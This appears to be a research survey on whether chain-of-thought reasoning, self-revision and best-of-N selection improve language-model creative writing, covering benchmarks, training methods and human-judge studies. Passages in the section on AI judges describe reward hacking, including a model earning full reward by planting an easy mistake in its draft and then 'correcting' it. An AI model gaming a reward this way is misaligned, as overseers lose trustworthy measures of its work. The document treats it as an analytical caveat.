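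Thinking also has uneven effects on tasks involving individual letters. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B did better with thinking off when it had one worked example to follow. For Gemma4-31B, thinking made almost no difference on four tasks it could already do nearly perfectly. Acrostics and poems that avoid a particular letter require similar control over letters, so thinking may help with them less than one would expect.

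Many creative-writing benchmarks score both literary quality and how well a story meets checkable requirements. lechmazur's *LLM Creative Story‑Writing Benchmark V4* requires every story to use ten set elements, such as an object, a setting and a motivation, and has AI graders score it on 18 questions, only eight of which are about craft. If thinking raised a model's total, the story could be better written, or it could just make better use of the required object.

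None of these tests isolates continuity of plot, such as whether a character who has died stays dead. The closest evidence concerns how well models analyse existing literature. *LitVISTA* (2026) found that thinking greatly improved GPT-5.1's account of how a narrative is structured but made the model less accurate on another part of the task. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 mostly did worse or less consistently with thinking on. A model that loses track of an existing plot while reasoning might also lose track of its own, but nobody has shown this.

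### Poetry

Thinking can help a model understand poems when the questions have set answers. *Do Large Language Models Perform Well on Comprehending Poetic Logic* (2026) tested models on modern Chinese poetry, with tasks such as filling in a missing image and putting lines in order. Thinking raised the average score of DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 18.5 points and that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 11.2. These gains are large, but they may not carry over to writing a new poem, where the next line has no right answer.

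Metre and rhyme can be checked in a new poem, but AI judges do not reliably check them. In *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025), two scholars scored 150 poems that models had written in the style of the Tang dynasty and found significant metrical errors that the AI judges had not penalized. If thinking corrected such errors, these judges might not score the poems any higher.

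*Shaer* (2026), a study of Arabic poetry generation, kept the two kinds of quality apart, and its three human raters scored only meaning and literary quality, not metre or length. They agreed far more than the readers of the psychological-depth stories. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.76 for how poetic a text was, while the story readers averaged 0.07. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the poetry raters scored single poems and the story readers chose between closely matched stories. Still, the figures suggest that readers of poetry can agree well enough for a small panel to give useful results.

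No published study appears to have asked people to compare poems that the same model wrote with thinking on and off. Such a study could use a program to check metre and rhyme and ask readers to judge the poems' overall quality, which would show whether thinking improves either or both.

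## Training models to revise while they think

In the pilot study for *R2-Write*, reasoning models rarely checked or revised their writing, so Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to criticize and revise a draft within its chain of thought. Its WritingBench score rose from 71.84 to 83.80. This is the strongest evidence so far that reasoning can help with writing, but it relies on AI judges at every stage, and the training changed more than the model's tendency to revise.

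### How R²-Write turns criticism into reflection

The training requires examples of a model catching and fixing its own mistakes. Liu and colleagues produced these examples with two models, a writer and a judge. They chose prompts on which a mid-sized Qwen model scored furthest below a reference answer, because these left the most room for revision.

For the library-book story, the writer model would plan and write a complete draft. The judge model would score it against lists of criteria and add written feedback, perhaps that the third paragraph gives away the ending. The writer, instructed not to mention outside feedback, would then restate the criticism as though it had spotted the problem itself, with phrases such as "Wait, I notice that...". It would set out a replacement for the faulty passage, then write a revised story for the judge to score again.

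If the score goes up, the reflection and the new version stay; otherwise, the earlier version stands. The loop ends when the story meets every point on the list for that prompt and reaches 8 out of 10 for general quality, or after three rounds.

The finished training example is written as if one model had done all of this. Its chain of thought contains the initial plan, the whole first draft and the successful reflections, and its answer is the last version that raised the score. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 3,000 such examples, covering both research reports and creative writing. After training, the model works without a judge or a list of criteria, so it has to predict what the judge would have criticized.

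### A reward for useful reflections

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and the training makes those with high rewards more likely. Liu and colleagues used 5,000 further prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1, the judge, compared each answer with the reference answer and gave an answer reward $R_a$ of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

The judge also picks out each reflection in the chain of thoughts and checks whether the problem is real and worth fixing, whether the proposed change fits the criteria, and whether the final text carries it out. A reflection that passes all three checks gets $r_i = +1$, and any other gets $r_i = -1$. The process reward is the average over the $K$ reflections:

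$$R_p = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} r_i$$

The total reward combines the two:

$$R = \begin{cases} 0.25\,R_a + 0.75\,R_p & \text{if } R_a > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } R_a = 0 \end{cases}$$

With these weights, the reflections count for more than the comparison with the reference. A story that beats its reference with three good reflections out of four earns 0.625, while one that ties but has four good reflections earns 0.875. A winning story whose reflections all fail earns −0.5, less than a losing story gets.

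Losing answers receive no process reward, so the model cannot raise its reward by attaching tidy reflections to a bad text. It could still get the full process reward by making an easy mistake in its draft and then correcting it.

With reinforcement learning on the answer reward alone, the model scored 82.22 on WritingBench. Adding the process reward raised the score to 83.80 and shortened the chains of thought by about 20%. In this comparison the better-scoring model used less computation per text, so the content of the reasoning seems to matter more than its length.

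### How much of the gain comes from revising

A model trained this way could improve for reasons other than revision, because the examples contain polished texts and come from more capable models. Liu and colleagues therefore trained several control versions of Qwen3-8B.

| Training given to Qwen3-8B | What the model learned from | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.84 |
| R²-Write-Last | The final revised answers, without any thoughts | 76.70 |
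| Reinforcement learning alone | The answer reward, without examples | 78.42 |
| Distill | A larger reasoning model's ordinary thoughts and answers | 78.82 |
| Distill, then reinforcement learning | The same examples, then the answer reward | 80.22 |
| R²-Write fine-tuning | Drafts, reflections and revised answers | 80.71 |
| R²-Write, then reinforcement learning | The same examples, then the answer reward | 82.22 |
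| R²-Write, then reinforcement learning with process reward | The same examples, then both rewards | 83.80 |

Most of the improvement was available without teaching the model to revise. R²-Write fine-tuning added 8.9 points, while Distill, which taught no special habit of revising, added 7.0. After reinforcement learning, the full method was 3.6 points ahead of the Distill version, out of a total gain of 12. Liu and colleagues conclude from these controls that the reflections are the main source of the gain, but the scores support only a smaller contribution.

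Even the remaining few points may not all come from revising. The R²-Write examples end in texts that the writer model had improved under a judge's criticism, while the Distill examples end in the larger model's first attempts. The two sets therefore differ in the quality of their answers as well as in their thoughts. R²-Write-Last keeps the improved answers and scores 4.0 points below R²-Write fine-tuning, but it drops the planning along with the reflections, and the lack of planning could account for some of that gap. A cleaner control would remove only the reflections.

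The argument for teaching models to revise started from the idea that a second look can catch checkable faults. But when DeepSeek-V3.1 sorted the trained model's useful revisions on WritingBench, only 10.5% fixed a departure from the request and 19.9% fixed an error of fact or logic. The other 69.6% were general improvements, such as more detail, clearer language or better flow. These might well improve a story, but that is a matter of judgment.

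The example Liu and colleagues print for WritingBench is a plan for a shopping centre's eighth anniversary. The model's first reflection identifies an overlap between a celebrity appearance and a light show in the same plaza. Later reflections raise the celebrities' fees and add targets for visitor numbers. These corrections are sensible, but they show little about whether the model could detect a flat line of dialogue.

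### Working backwards from finished texts

Liu and colleagues took their creative-writing prompts and reference answers from an earlier project, *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (Wang, Que and colleagues, 2025), which also tried to teach reasoning about writing. Wang, Que and colleagues started from finished texts and worked out a chain of thoughts that could have led to each one. The texts included popular stories from a Reddit writing forum and classic literature, for which GPT-4o wrote prompts.

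For a prompt $x$ and a finished text $y$, the method looks for the chain of thoughts $z$ that makes the text easiest for a language model to predict:

$$z^* = \arg\min_{z}\ \mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x, z)$$

Perplexity (PPL) is low when a model gives high probability to the words that actually come next. A model first writes a rough plan. The procedure then goes through it one segment at a time, generates more detailed alternatives, and keeps whichever version gives the finished text the lowest perplexity. No judge has to score the thoughts, because the finished text serves as the standard.

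Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3's 8-billion-parameter base model on 20,000 of these chains, mixed with reasoning about mathematics, code and science. The result, DeepWriter-8B, scored 70.57 in WritingBench's literature and arts category, compared with 77.91 for GPT-4o.

Wang and colleagues' controls come closer than those for R²-Write to isolating the effect of the thoughts. When they paired the same texts with the rough first plans instead of the refined chains, the literature score fell to 65.66. When they stopped prompting for phrases such as "Hmm" and "Wait" in the chains, it fell to 62.04, while no other category lost more than 4 points. They take this as a sign that exploring and reconsidering are especially useful in artistic writing. But no longer prompting for these phrases lowered the score more than skipping the whole search for better thoughts, which is odd, and part of the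 drop could be chance variation between training runs.

Claude 3.7 gave all these WritingBench scores, and GPT-4o scored a second benchmark, so the evidence for DeepWriter includes no human judgments. The gain also looks much smaller in a test by another team, Liu and colleagues, where the trained model scored 73.10, barely above the 71.84 of Qwen3-8B without the method.

### Thinking learned from rewards alone

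A model can also learn to think about writing without seeing any examples. *LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model Qwen2.5-32B, with separate rewards for suitable length, writing quality and format. One version had to plan and review its work in a chain of thought before answering. A control version had the same training but answered immediately.

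Thinking helped far more on one automatic test than on the other. On Arena-Write, a set of 100 writing prompts, the thinking version reached a rating of 1,221 and the direct version 668. By the formula behind Arena's ratings, this 553-point gap corresponds to a 96% win rate. On WritingBench, they scored 8.12 and 8.04 out of 10 overall, and 7.8 and 7.6 in literature and art.

The benefit was by far larger on Arena-Write, the test most closely related to the training signal. Its judge was Qwen2.5-72B, the model from which Wu and colleagues had built their reward model for writing quality. This overlap may explain the larger benefit, but the test's design may too. Arena-Write uses direct comparisons, which can pick up differences that marks out of 10 miss, and 40% of its prompts ask for more than 2,000 words, where the thinking version's better control of length would help.

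Training on more text raised the model's WritingBench score much more than thinking did. Wu and colleagues trained another version on 30 billion tokens, mostly from books, reports and academic papers, before the reinforcement learning. The extra training raised the overall score from 8.12 to 8.69 and the literature and art score from 7.8 to 8.4.

The chains of thought also lengthened early in training and then levelled off. Wu and colleagues suggest that drafting whole paragraphs in advance adds little and uses up space the answer needs. R²-Write's examples, by contrast, put an entire first draft in the chain of thought. But Wu and colleagues limited the thoughts and answer together to 14,000 tokens, and the chains might have kept growing with a higher limit.

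Planning could also suit long pieces better than short ones. *UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds this assumption into its rewards. A text gains or loses 2 points depending on whether a reward model ranks it above another attempt by the same model, and it loses 5 points if the model plans a short piece or fails to plan a long one. Because this penalty is larger than any possible gain from better writing, the model mostly learned to plan when the reward required it, though the paper describes the model's ability to choose between planning and writing directly as emergent.

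Their results also cast doubt on the idea that planning spoils short pieces. Before this training, an automatic evaluation rated 43.6% of Qwen3-8B's short Chinese greetings excellent with thinking off and 68.0% with thinking on. After training, the figure was 93.6%. On WritingBench, the training raised the model's score from 77.11 to 82.42, and its score in literature and art from 73.68 to 80.80.

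WritingBench scores from different papers can't be compared directly. The finished LongWriter-Zero model scored the equivalent of 86.9 in its creators' test, 80.3 in Wei and colleagues' table, and 76.6 in Liu and colleagues' table. Wei and colleagues also list two scores for Qwen3-8B with thinking on in the same table, 75.56 and 77.11. That 1.55-point gap is nearly as large as the 1.9 points separating R²-Write fine-tuning from Distill.

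### AI judges in both training and testing

In R²-Write, LongWriter-Zero and UniCreative, an AI judge or reward model supplies the training signal, and other AI judges mark most of the results. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple way to describe the danger. It treats a judge's score for a text $y$ as a sum:

$$J(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

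Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the text's real quality, $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases, such as scoring long or flattering answers too highly, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Training raises $J$, either by increasing $r_{\text{true}}$ or by increasing $B$. Researchers call it reward hacking when training increases $B$ instead of real quality.

Using a different judge for the test solves only part of the problem. The second judge has its own bias term $B'$, so the improvement it measures over many texts is roughly the change in $r_{\text{true}}$ plus the change in $B'$. If both judges rate elaborate imagery more highly than readers do, a model trained to score well with one will also score well with the other.

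R²-Write has some protection against this because different models provided its training rewards and its WritingBench scores. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the rewards, and a smaller critic model gave the scores. According to Wu and colleagues, that critic learned from 50,000 human-annotated samples and agreed with human judgments 83% of the time.

However, in both the training and the test, a model marks each text against criteria specific to the prompt, so the training may teach the writing model to cover whatever such criteria are likely to include. This is useful in a plan for a shopping centre, but a story can cover every point and still be dull. UniCreative's training is even closer to its test, because Wei and colleagues generated some of their training prompts with WritingBench's method.

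Human experts accepted about 90% of the AI judges' marks, but they saw only texts from a model that had not been through R²-Write training. A judge can be much less reliable on texts from a model trained for hundreds of steps to produce what that judge rewards than on ordinary texts. Liu and colleagues report no human comparison of the finished texts, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of the 12-point gain a reader would notice.

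In *LLM Review*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested criticism and revision without any training. Three copies of a small model, each playing a different kind of writer, drafted science-fiction stories of about 300 words, criticized one another's drafts and revised their own. GPT-4o gave the revised stories an average of about 4.0 out of 5, and single drafts about 3.5. Nine students also rated stories, but only the revised ones, so their ratings don't show whether they would have preferred these to the single drafts.

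The copies made about two thirds of that gain when they read one another's drafts and revised their own without a critic. Explicit criticism may therefore have added only about 0.15 points.

Wu and colleagues had three annotators with undergraduate degrees compare the finished LongWriter-Zero with two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B-A22B. The annotators preferred LongWriter-Zero overall, though they declared more ties than the AI judge did. This is evidence that training on an AI reward can produce writing that people like. It doesn't show that thinking was responsible, because the finished model had also had the extra training on books and reports, and the annotators did not compare the thinking and direct versions. The prompts covered many kinds of writing besides fiction.

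### Human comparisons

Two experiments rely on human readers for their main result, and neither uses an AI judge's score as its training signal. For *COIG-Writer*, Li, Ying, Qu and colleagues (2025) collected 1,665 Chinese texts in 51 genres, from martial-arts fiction and poetry to advertising. University students then reconstructed a plausible prompt for each text and the decisions that might have led to it, including choices of structure, tone and plot. These reconstructed thoughts are informed guesses rather than the writers' own records.

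The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these creative examples and 20,000 general ones, and trained a baseline on the general examples alone. Four graduate evaluators compared the two models' texts without knowing which model wrote which. On 204 Chinese prompts, they preferred the model trained with the creative examples in 62.75% of comparisons, a result very unlikely to be due to chance. On 353 English prompts, they preferred it in 46.46%, a difference from 50% that could be due to chance.

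The benefit depended heavily on the general examples. With only 10,000 of them, the model tied with the baseline in Chinese, and with none, it won 35.78% of the comparisons. *COIG-Writer* describes the stories by the model trained without general examples as well structured but stilted, and the baseline's as fluent but poorly connected from one paragraph to the next. So learning from reconstructed decisions may help with structure more than with style.

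People clearly preferred the winning model, but better thinking may not be the reason. The model was trained on 1,665 selected creative texts absent from the baseline's training, and no control model was trained on those texts without the thoughts. R²-Write-Last gained nearly 5 points from finished texts alone, so the texts could easily explain part of the preference here too.

Alexander Gurung and Mirella Lapata avoided this difficulty by not training the model that writes the prose. In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, they trained a separate copy of the model to produce only a detailed plan for the next chapter of a novel. This copy is given a sketch of the whole story, a summary so far, notes on the main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of what should happen next. The untrained model then writes the chapter from the same material and the plan.

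The reward comes from real novels. For each plan $a$, the untrained copy measures how much easier the plan makes it to predict the published chapter $y$ from the story information $x$:

$$I = \left[1 - \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x, a)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x)}\right] \times 100$$

An improvement of at least 2% receives the full reward of 1, smaller improvements receive 0.9 or 0.5, and anything below 0.05% receives nothing. This method uses perplexity on finished texts directly as a reward, whereas Wang and colleagues use it to select thoughts for fine-tuning. The training set had about 1,000 chapters from 22 books, all published in 2024 or later so that the model was unlikely to have seen them.

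People who work in creative writing, recruited online, compared chapters for four other books. Excluding ties, they preferred chapters written with the trained model's plans to chapters written without a plan 76.5% of the time, and to chapters written with the untrained model's plans 64.7% of the time. Each comparison had only 20 pairs, and the percentages match 13 and 11 wins out of 17. Chance alone would produce at least 13 wins about 2% of the time and at least 11 about 17% of the time. The results are therefore fairly good evidence that a plan from the trained model is better than no plan, but weak evidence that the training improved the plans.

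The gains were also uneven. The preference over chapters without a plan was 81.2% for creativity and 80.0% for language, but only 52.9% for plot and 46.7% for character. The low figures for plot and character are surprising because the method trains only planning. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the overall benefit was smaller, and readers preferred the untrained plans for creativity and language.

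Rewarding a model for predicting a published chapter gives little credit to a plan for an equally good but different chapter. Still, the reward correlated modestly with readers' preferences across 60 comparisons (0.33), a result unlikely to be due to chance. Gurung and Lapata taught their model to plan, not to criticize and rewrite a draft, so their result supports reasoning before writing more directly than it supports revision. In their early trials, readers almost always preferred the published chapters to anything the models wrote.

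## Nine professional writers rank the best of twenty edits

Most of the evidence that revision improves a model's writing comes from AI judges. Chakrabarty and colleagues, who combined revision with selection, had professional writers judge the results. The writers ranked the edit chosen by the reward model against two other versions and clearly preferred it. This is the best evidence so far that selection can improve creative writing, although the texts were only a few hundred words long.

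### A scorer trained on professional edits

The Writing Quality Reward Model (WQRM) was trained on pairs of unedited and edited paragraphs that the same researchers had collected for an earlier paper, *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025). They turned published paragraphs into writing instructions, had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B follow them, and hired 18 professional writers to edit the results.

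For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, eight writers first marked weak phrases in 25 AI-written samples each and described every problem in their own words. To decide what the editors should look for, the researchers sorted these problems into seven categories, including clichés, unnecessary exposition, awkward phrasing and a lack of specific detail.

Edits show what a writer objected to much more precisely than the usual preference data, in which a person picks the better of two separately written texts. Two such texts can differ in dozens of ways, and both may be bad. An edited paragraph differs from the original only where the writer saw something to fix.

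Chakrabarty and colleagues had 1,282 of these pairs, with paragraphs of 150 to 400 words. (The March 2025 version of the earlier paper reports 1,057 paragraphs and 8,035 edits, nearly eight per paragraph.) Each paragraph has a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. In one paragraph, a driver waits for a phone call during a storm. The editor's cuts included a comparison between the rain and the narrator's heartbeat, and the score rose from 3.3 to 7.0.

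The team trained WQRM on 1,000 pairs and kept the rest for tuning and testing. Each pair supplied four exercises: in two, the model had to pick the better paragraph, with the order swapped between them, and in the other two it had to score one paragraph alone. The team built WQRM on ModernBERT-Large, a small model that processes text but does not generate it. On the team's own benchmark, WQRM reached a pairwise accuracy of 74.3%, higher than the versions they built on the far larger Llama 3.1 70B.

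WQRM scores a paragraph without access to the instruction that prompted it, so the score can reflect better prose but not whether the text has dropped something the user asked for. This limitation matters less for edits, which stay close to the draft, than it would for twenty independent drafts.

To check whether the score also responds to small improvements, the researchers undid the professional edits in their test paragraphs and put them back one at a time. Each restored edit raised the median score by about 0.2, even though the training data contained only paragraphs with all the edits or none. WQRM is thus sensitive to the kind of improvement these editors make, but the test does not show whether a better plot would also raise the score.

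### From one draft to twenty edits

To produce the edits, Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on the same training pairs. Each model lists the weak phrases in a draft and names the problem with each, writes a replacement for every phrase, and then returns the full revised paragraph. One training example labels a sentence about the hum of machinery in a dimly lit room as awkward and replaces it with one in which the hum fills the room with "an unfamiliar yet gentle melody." The replacement is somewhat clichéd itself, so the models were not always learning from good prose.

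The list of faults and replacements is a short chain of thought, but it allows only narrow revisions. In the library-book story, an editor working this way might replace the librarian's knowing smile with something more specific, but it would not change the narrator, the order of scenes or the ending.

GPT-4o and Llama each wrote 50 of the experiment's 100 first drafts, in response to 90 instructions for literary fiction, non-fiction and product marketing. The team based the fiction and non-fiction instructions on paragraphs by expert writers and on news articles, and the marketing instructions on products recommended by the review site Wirecutter.

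For each draft $y_0$, the fine-tuned version of the same model wrote twenty edits, $y_1, \ldots, y_{20}$. WQRM gave each text a score $r(y)$, and the researchers removed any edit that scored below the draft. The top-scored edit is

$$y^* = \underset{i\,:\,r(y_i)\,\ge\,r(y_0)}{\arg\max}\; r(y_i)$$

The writers read the first draft, the top-scored edit, and an edit drawn at random from the rest. The random edit's advantage over the first draft measures the benefit of editing. The top-scored edit's advantage over the random one measures the benefit of choosing, because the same model wrote both edits in the same way.

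Removing the low-scoring edits doesn't change which edit ranks first, but it takes the worst candidates out of the pool that supplies the random edit. The random edit is therefore probably better than the single edit a user would get without a scorer. If so, the experiment slightly overstates the benefit of editing and understates the benefit of selection.

The twenty edited versions of a 300-word passage total about 8,000 tokens, not counting the lists of faults. In the psychological-depth study, GPT-5 used about as many reasoning tokens per story when it set its own reasoning effort.

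### What the writers preferred

Nine writers ranked the versions, three to each set, which gave 300 rankings. The top-scored edit had an average rank of 1.58, the random edit 2.09 and the first draft 2.26. If there were no ties, an average rank of 1.58 means the top-scored edit won 71% of its comparisons with the other two versions.

The benefit of selection is unlikely to be due to chance. If the writers had ranked at random, the gap between two average ranks over 100 sets would have a standard error of about 0.14. The gap between the top-scored and random edits is 0.51, more than three times as large. The random edit's lead over the first draft is 0.17, which could easily be luck. The earlier project provides better evidence for editing. In it, Chakrabarty and colleagues found that professionals ranked AI-edited paragraphs above unedited ones, and paragraphs edited by other professionals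 above both.

In the example Chakrabarty and colleagues print in full, a novelist remembers showing a first book to a father who has since died. WQRM scored the draft 3.30, the random edit 4.43 and the top-scored edit 6.84, and the writers ranked them in the same order. The draft runs to about 275 words and ends by comparing the father's belief to a compass. The top-scored edit is a third shorter and ends with the narrator still hearing the father's voice. It is tighter and less sentimental, but parts of it are weak. The father now lingers over the pages "to take in the feeling of things", and death looms over the narrator for no apparent reason.

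Across all the sets, WQRM's rankings matched the writers' preferences 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when two scores differed by more than a point. An individual writer chose the higher-scoring version only 55% of the time when the two were within half a point of each other, but 80% of the time when they were more than three points apart. The majority choice of the three writers matched WQRM's rankings more often than individual choices did. So if twenty edits have nearly equal scores, it probably matters little which one the user gets.

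However, the rise from 55% to 80% may overstate WQRM's accuracy. The researchers removed edits that scored below the draft, so the draft always has the lowest score in its set, and the widest gap is always between it and the top-scored edit. Writers who preferred any edited text to the draft would agree with WQRM's scores more often at wide gaps, even if those scores did not separate better edits from worse ones. The top-scored edit's lead over the random edit is better evidence that the scores do separate them.

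If the 66% agreement refers to individual choices, the nine writers must have agreed with one another somewhat more than the readers in the psychological-depth study did. Had they agreed as little as those readers, even a perfect scorer could have matched their individual choices at most about 60% of the time. The higher agreement is plausible, since three versions of one paragraph differ mainly in how well they are written, while two separate stories can appeal to different people for different reasons.

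An appendix breaks the rankings down by kind of writing and by model, and the top-scored edit had the best average rank in all six combinations. The writers preferred it most strongly in fiction, and more strongly for GPT-4o's texts than for Llama's. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that this is because WQRM's training data was mostly fiction and contained nothing by Llama. The second part of that explanation is puzzling, because the earlier paper lists Llama 3.1 70B among the models whose paragraphs the professionals edited. The differences between combinations could also be chance, since each had only about 17 of the 100 drafts.

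### How far the result extends

The experiment shows that a scorer trained on expert edits can pick versions that other experts prefer. But students of graduate writing programmes edited WQRM's training paragraphs, and the nine judges came from similar programmes. The two groups' agreement may partly reflect what these programmes teach, such as restraint and a dislike of explained emotion. Readers with other tastes might not see the same improvement.

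The models are also old. WQRM learned to recognize the faults of models from 2024, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 produced many of them. A current model may have fewer of those faults, leaving less for selection to remove, or it may have newer faults that writers didn't correct in WQRM's training data. Because every draft had twenty edits, the experiment doesn't show whether five would have done nearly as well or a hundred would have done better.

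Chakrabarty and colleagues say the method reduces characteristic faults of AI writing but leaves it far from expert quality. To measure this gap, they retrained WQRM with an extra 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, each given the maximum score of 10, and 80 published paragraphs by graduate writing students, each given 7.5. They then used it to score texts written from prompts of about 30 words. The award-winning authors' originals had a median of 8.9, while the medians for AI models ranged from 4.8 to 6.6.

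When the prompt instead supplied 150 to 200 words of detailed content, the newest models reached a median of about 7.0, and graduate students working from the same details reached 8.6. All of these scores come from WQRM rather than human readers, and its retraining had taught it to give high scores to some of the same authors. The scores are therefore not a reliable measure of how much better the authors write.

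Still, the models' scores improved when someone else had decided what the passage would contain. This suggests that the models are weak partly because they choose material poorly, which rewriting phrases can do little to fix. If the library-book story has a dull reason for the forty-year delay, all twenty edits will have it too. Sixteen independent drafts might contain sixteen different reasons, so choosing among them could in principle improve the story more. But the scorer's task would also be harder, because it would have to judge plot and character as well as sentences.

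### Selection among whole stories

Two larger experiments have tested selection among independent drafts with human readers. The results are less impressive, or at least harder to interpret.

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on 43,827 pairs of human-written stories from a Reddit writing forum, treating the story with more upvotes as the preferred one. They then had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and used the reward model to rank them. They showed the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked stories for each prompt to 46 online workers in the United States and Britain, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. The workers chose the highest-ranked story 56.4% of the time.

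Fein and colleagues present this as confirmation that their model's rankings match human preferences. The result points that way, but the effect is small for a comparison between the best and worst of 64 stories. Someone using best-of-N wants to know how much better the chosen story is than an ordinary draft. If an ordinary draft lies midway between the two extremes on a Bradley–Terry scale, readers would prefer the chosen story only about 53% of the time.

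The result is also imprecise. With one pair per prompt, there were roughly 400 to 520 votes, which would give a margin of error of at least 4 points if every vote were independent. The actual margin is wider because many votes concern the same pair.

The same reward model matched the Reddit votes on 78% of the pairs in a separate test set. It may have learned what makes one human story more popular than another, which might not help it rank stories by GPT-4.1. But similar drafts or divided readers could also explain the fall to 56.4%. The workers' individual votes on each pair could help to separate these explanations. Even splits on most pairs would mean that the stories were too similar or the readers disagreed, while frequent agreement on the lower-ranked story would mean that the reward model ranked the stories badly.

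Xia and colleagues collected more informative data. They had Llama 3.1 70B write sixteen stories for each of about 100 premises. Two annotators independently ranked all sixteen stories for each premise, and a senior annotator settled any differences. The annotators were students of English who already held a bachelor's degree, which puts them between lay readers and the professionals of the nine-writer study in expertise.

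Several reward models then selected a top story from each set of sixteen. The models were compared in pairs, and the one whose selection placed higher in the human ranking won. StoryReward, the team's own reward model, lost fewer than 30% of these comparisons and won or tied the rest, with a tie meaning that both models selected the same story.

This shows that StoryReward selects better than its rivals, but not how much selection improves the story. Xia and colleagues do not compare its choices with a draft picked at random, though they could easily do so from their rankings. A random draft would have an average position of 8.5 out of 16, so selection would be very useful if StoryReward's choices averaged fourth, but nearly pointless if they averaged eighth.

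On the team's separate test with four stories to choose from, where guessing gives 25%, seven of the eight existing reward models scored between 15% and 33%. Beating selectors this weak may be roughly equivalent to beating a random draft, or easier, because some of them did clearly worse than guessing.

The best version of StoryReward scored 75.0% on that test. Choosing among sixteen drafts by one model is probably harder, because the test mixes stories by different models and often includes stories by people. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that StoryReward still has trouble finding the best of several good, similar AI stories.

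They also found that the stories StoryReward selected varied more extremely in sentence length than the stories people had preferred. It had apparently learned to score a mixture of very short and very long sentences highly, perhaps because human writers in its training data often wrote that way. A few abrupt sentences can improve a story, but a scorer that rewards them whether or not they do will sometimes pick the wrong draft.

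WQRM was one of the eight reward models in the four-way test, and it scored 24.0%, no better than a guess. It did best (31.1%) when the preferred story differed mainly in fluency and worst (16.6%) when it differed mainly in coherence, as one would expect of a scorer trained to recognize polished paragraphs. One weakness of the test is that, for many groups, a panel of AI models proposed the ranking and people only confirmed it. Even so, WQRM's success with edited passages gives little reason to trust it with complete stories.

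No one appears to have repeated the nine-writer study with whole stories or newer models. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) comes close in some respects, because expert screenwriters chose the better story in 500 pairs and people compared its finished stories with those of other methods. But the project used its reward model to train a story generator, so the comparisons with other methods measure the effect of training, not of choosing among drafts.

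No one seems to have tested best-of-N selection on poetry with human judges, though poems would suit such a test well. Expert readers could rank sixteen sonnets in the time it takes to read two or three short stories, and a program could first discard any that break the metre or rhyme scheme.

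## How much best-of-N can gain when the judge is imperfect

Each experiment with human readers used a single pool size, such as twenty edits or 64 drafts. Basic statistics can roughly estimate how other pool sizes and other judges would perform. These estimates are only illustrative, because they assume that quality and scores follow a normal distribution, which real scores do not, and they use judge accuracies that researchers measured on other sets of pairs.

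### From pairwise accuracy to expected gain

Suppose a model writes hundreds of drafts of the library-book story and a reader rates each one. The standard deviation of the ratings, $s$, measures how widely the drafts vary in quality. About two thirds of the ratings are within $s$ of the average, and about one in 44 is more than $2s$ above it.

A perfect judge always picks the best draft, so its gain depends only on how much better the best of N drafts tends to be than the average draft. Let $m(N)$ be that difference in standard deviations. It is about 1.03 for 4 drafts, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100.

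A real judge picks the draft with the highest score, which may not be the best one. The correlation $r$ between score and quality is 1 if the score tracks quality perfectly and 0 if the two are unrelated. The highest of N scores is also about $m(N)$ standard deviations above average. But if score and quality are jointly normal, a draft that is one standard deviation above average in score is, on average, only $r$ standard deviations above average in quality. The expected gain is therefore

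$$\text{gain} = r \times s \times m(N)$$

Researchers usually publish a judge's pairwise accuracy, $p$, rather than $r$. For two random drafts with jointly normal scores and quality, $p$ depends only on $r$:

$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

with the angle in radians. WQRM, the reward model trained on professional edits, agreed with professional writers 66% of the time, which gives an $r$ of about 0.48. A weaker judge that is right 52.7% of the time has an $r$ of only about 0.085.

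The table gives the expected gain for these two judges and a perfect one. The percentage in brackets is how often a reader who always prefers the better draft would choose the selected draft over a new, unselected one.

| Drafts | Perfect judge | 66% accuracy | 52.7% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03s (80%) | 0.50s (64%) | 0.09s (52%) |
| 20 | 1.87s (95%) | 0.90s (75%) | 0.16s (54%) |
| 100 | 2.51s (99%) | 1.21s (82%) | 0.21s (56%) |

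Going from 20 drafts to 100 takes five times as much computation but adds only about 0.3s with the better judge and 0.05s with the weaker one. Replacing the weaker judge with the better one adds 0.74s with no extra drafts. A perfect judge choosing from five or six drafts could match the 66% judge choosing from 100.

More drafts add so little because drafts quickly become rarer as quality rises. Only about one in 740 is more than $3s$ above average, and about one in 32,000 is more than $4s$ above.

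Even with a perfect judge, the selected draft cannot win every comparison, because the new draft is better than all N in the pool with probability $1/(N+1)$. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the win rate therefore never exceeds $N/(N+1)$.

The table's 75% for twenty drafts is close to the result of the nine-writer study, where the top-scored edit won about 71% of its comparisons. This supports the formula only weakly, because the 66% accuracy comes from the same rankings and because Chakrabarty and colleagues compared edits of one draft rather than independent drafts.

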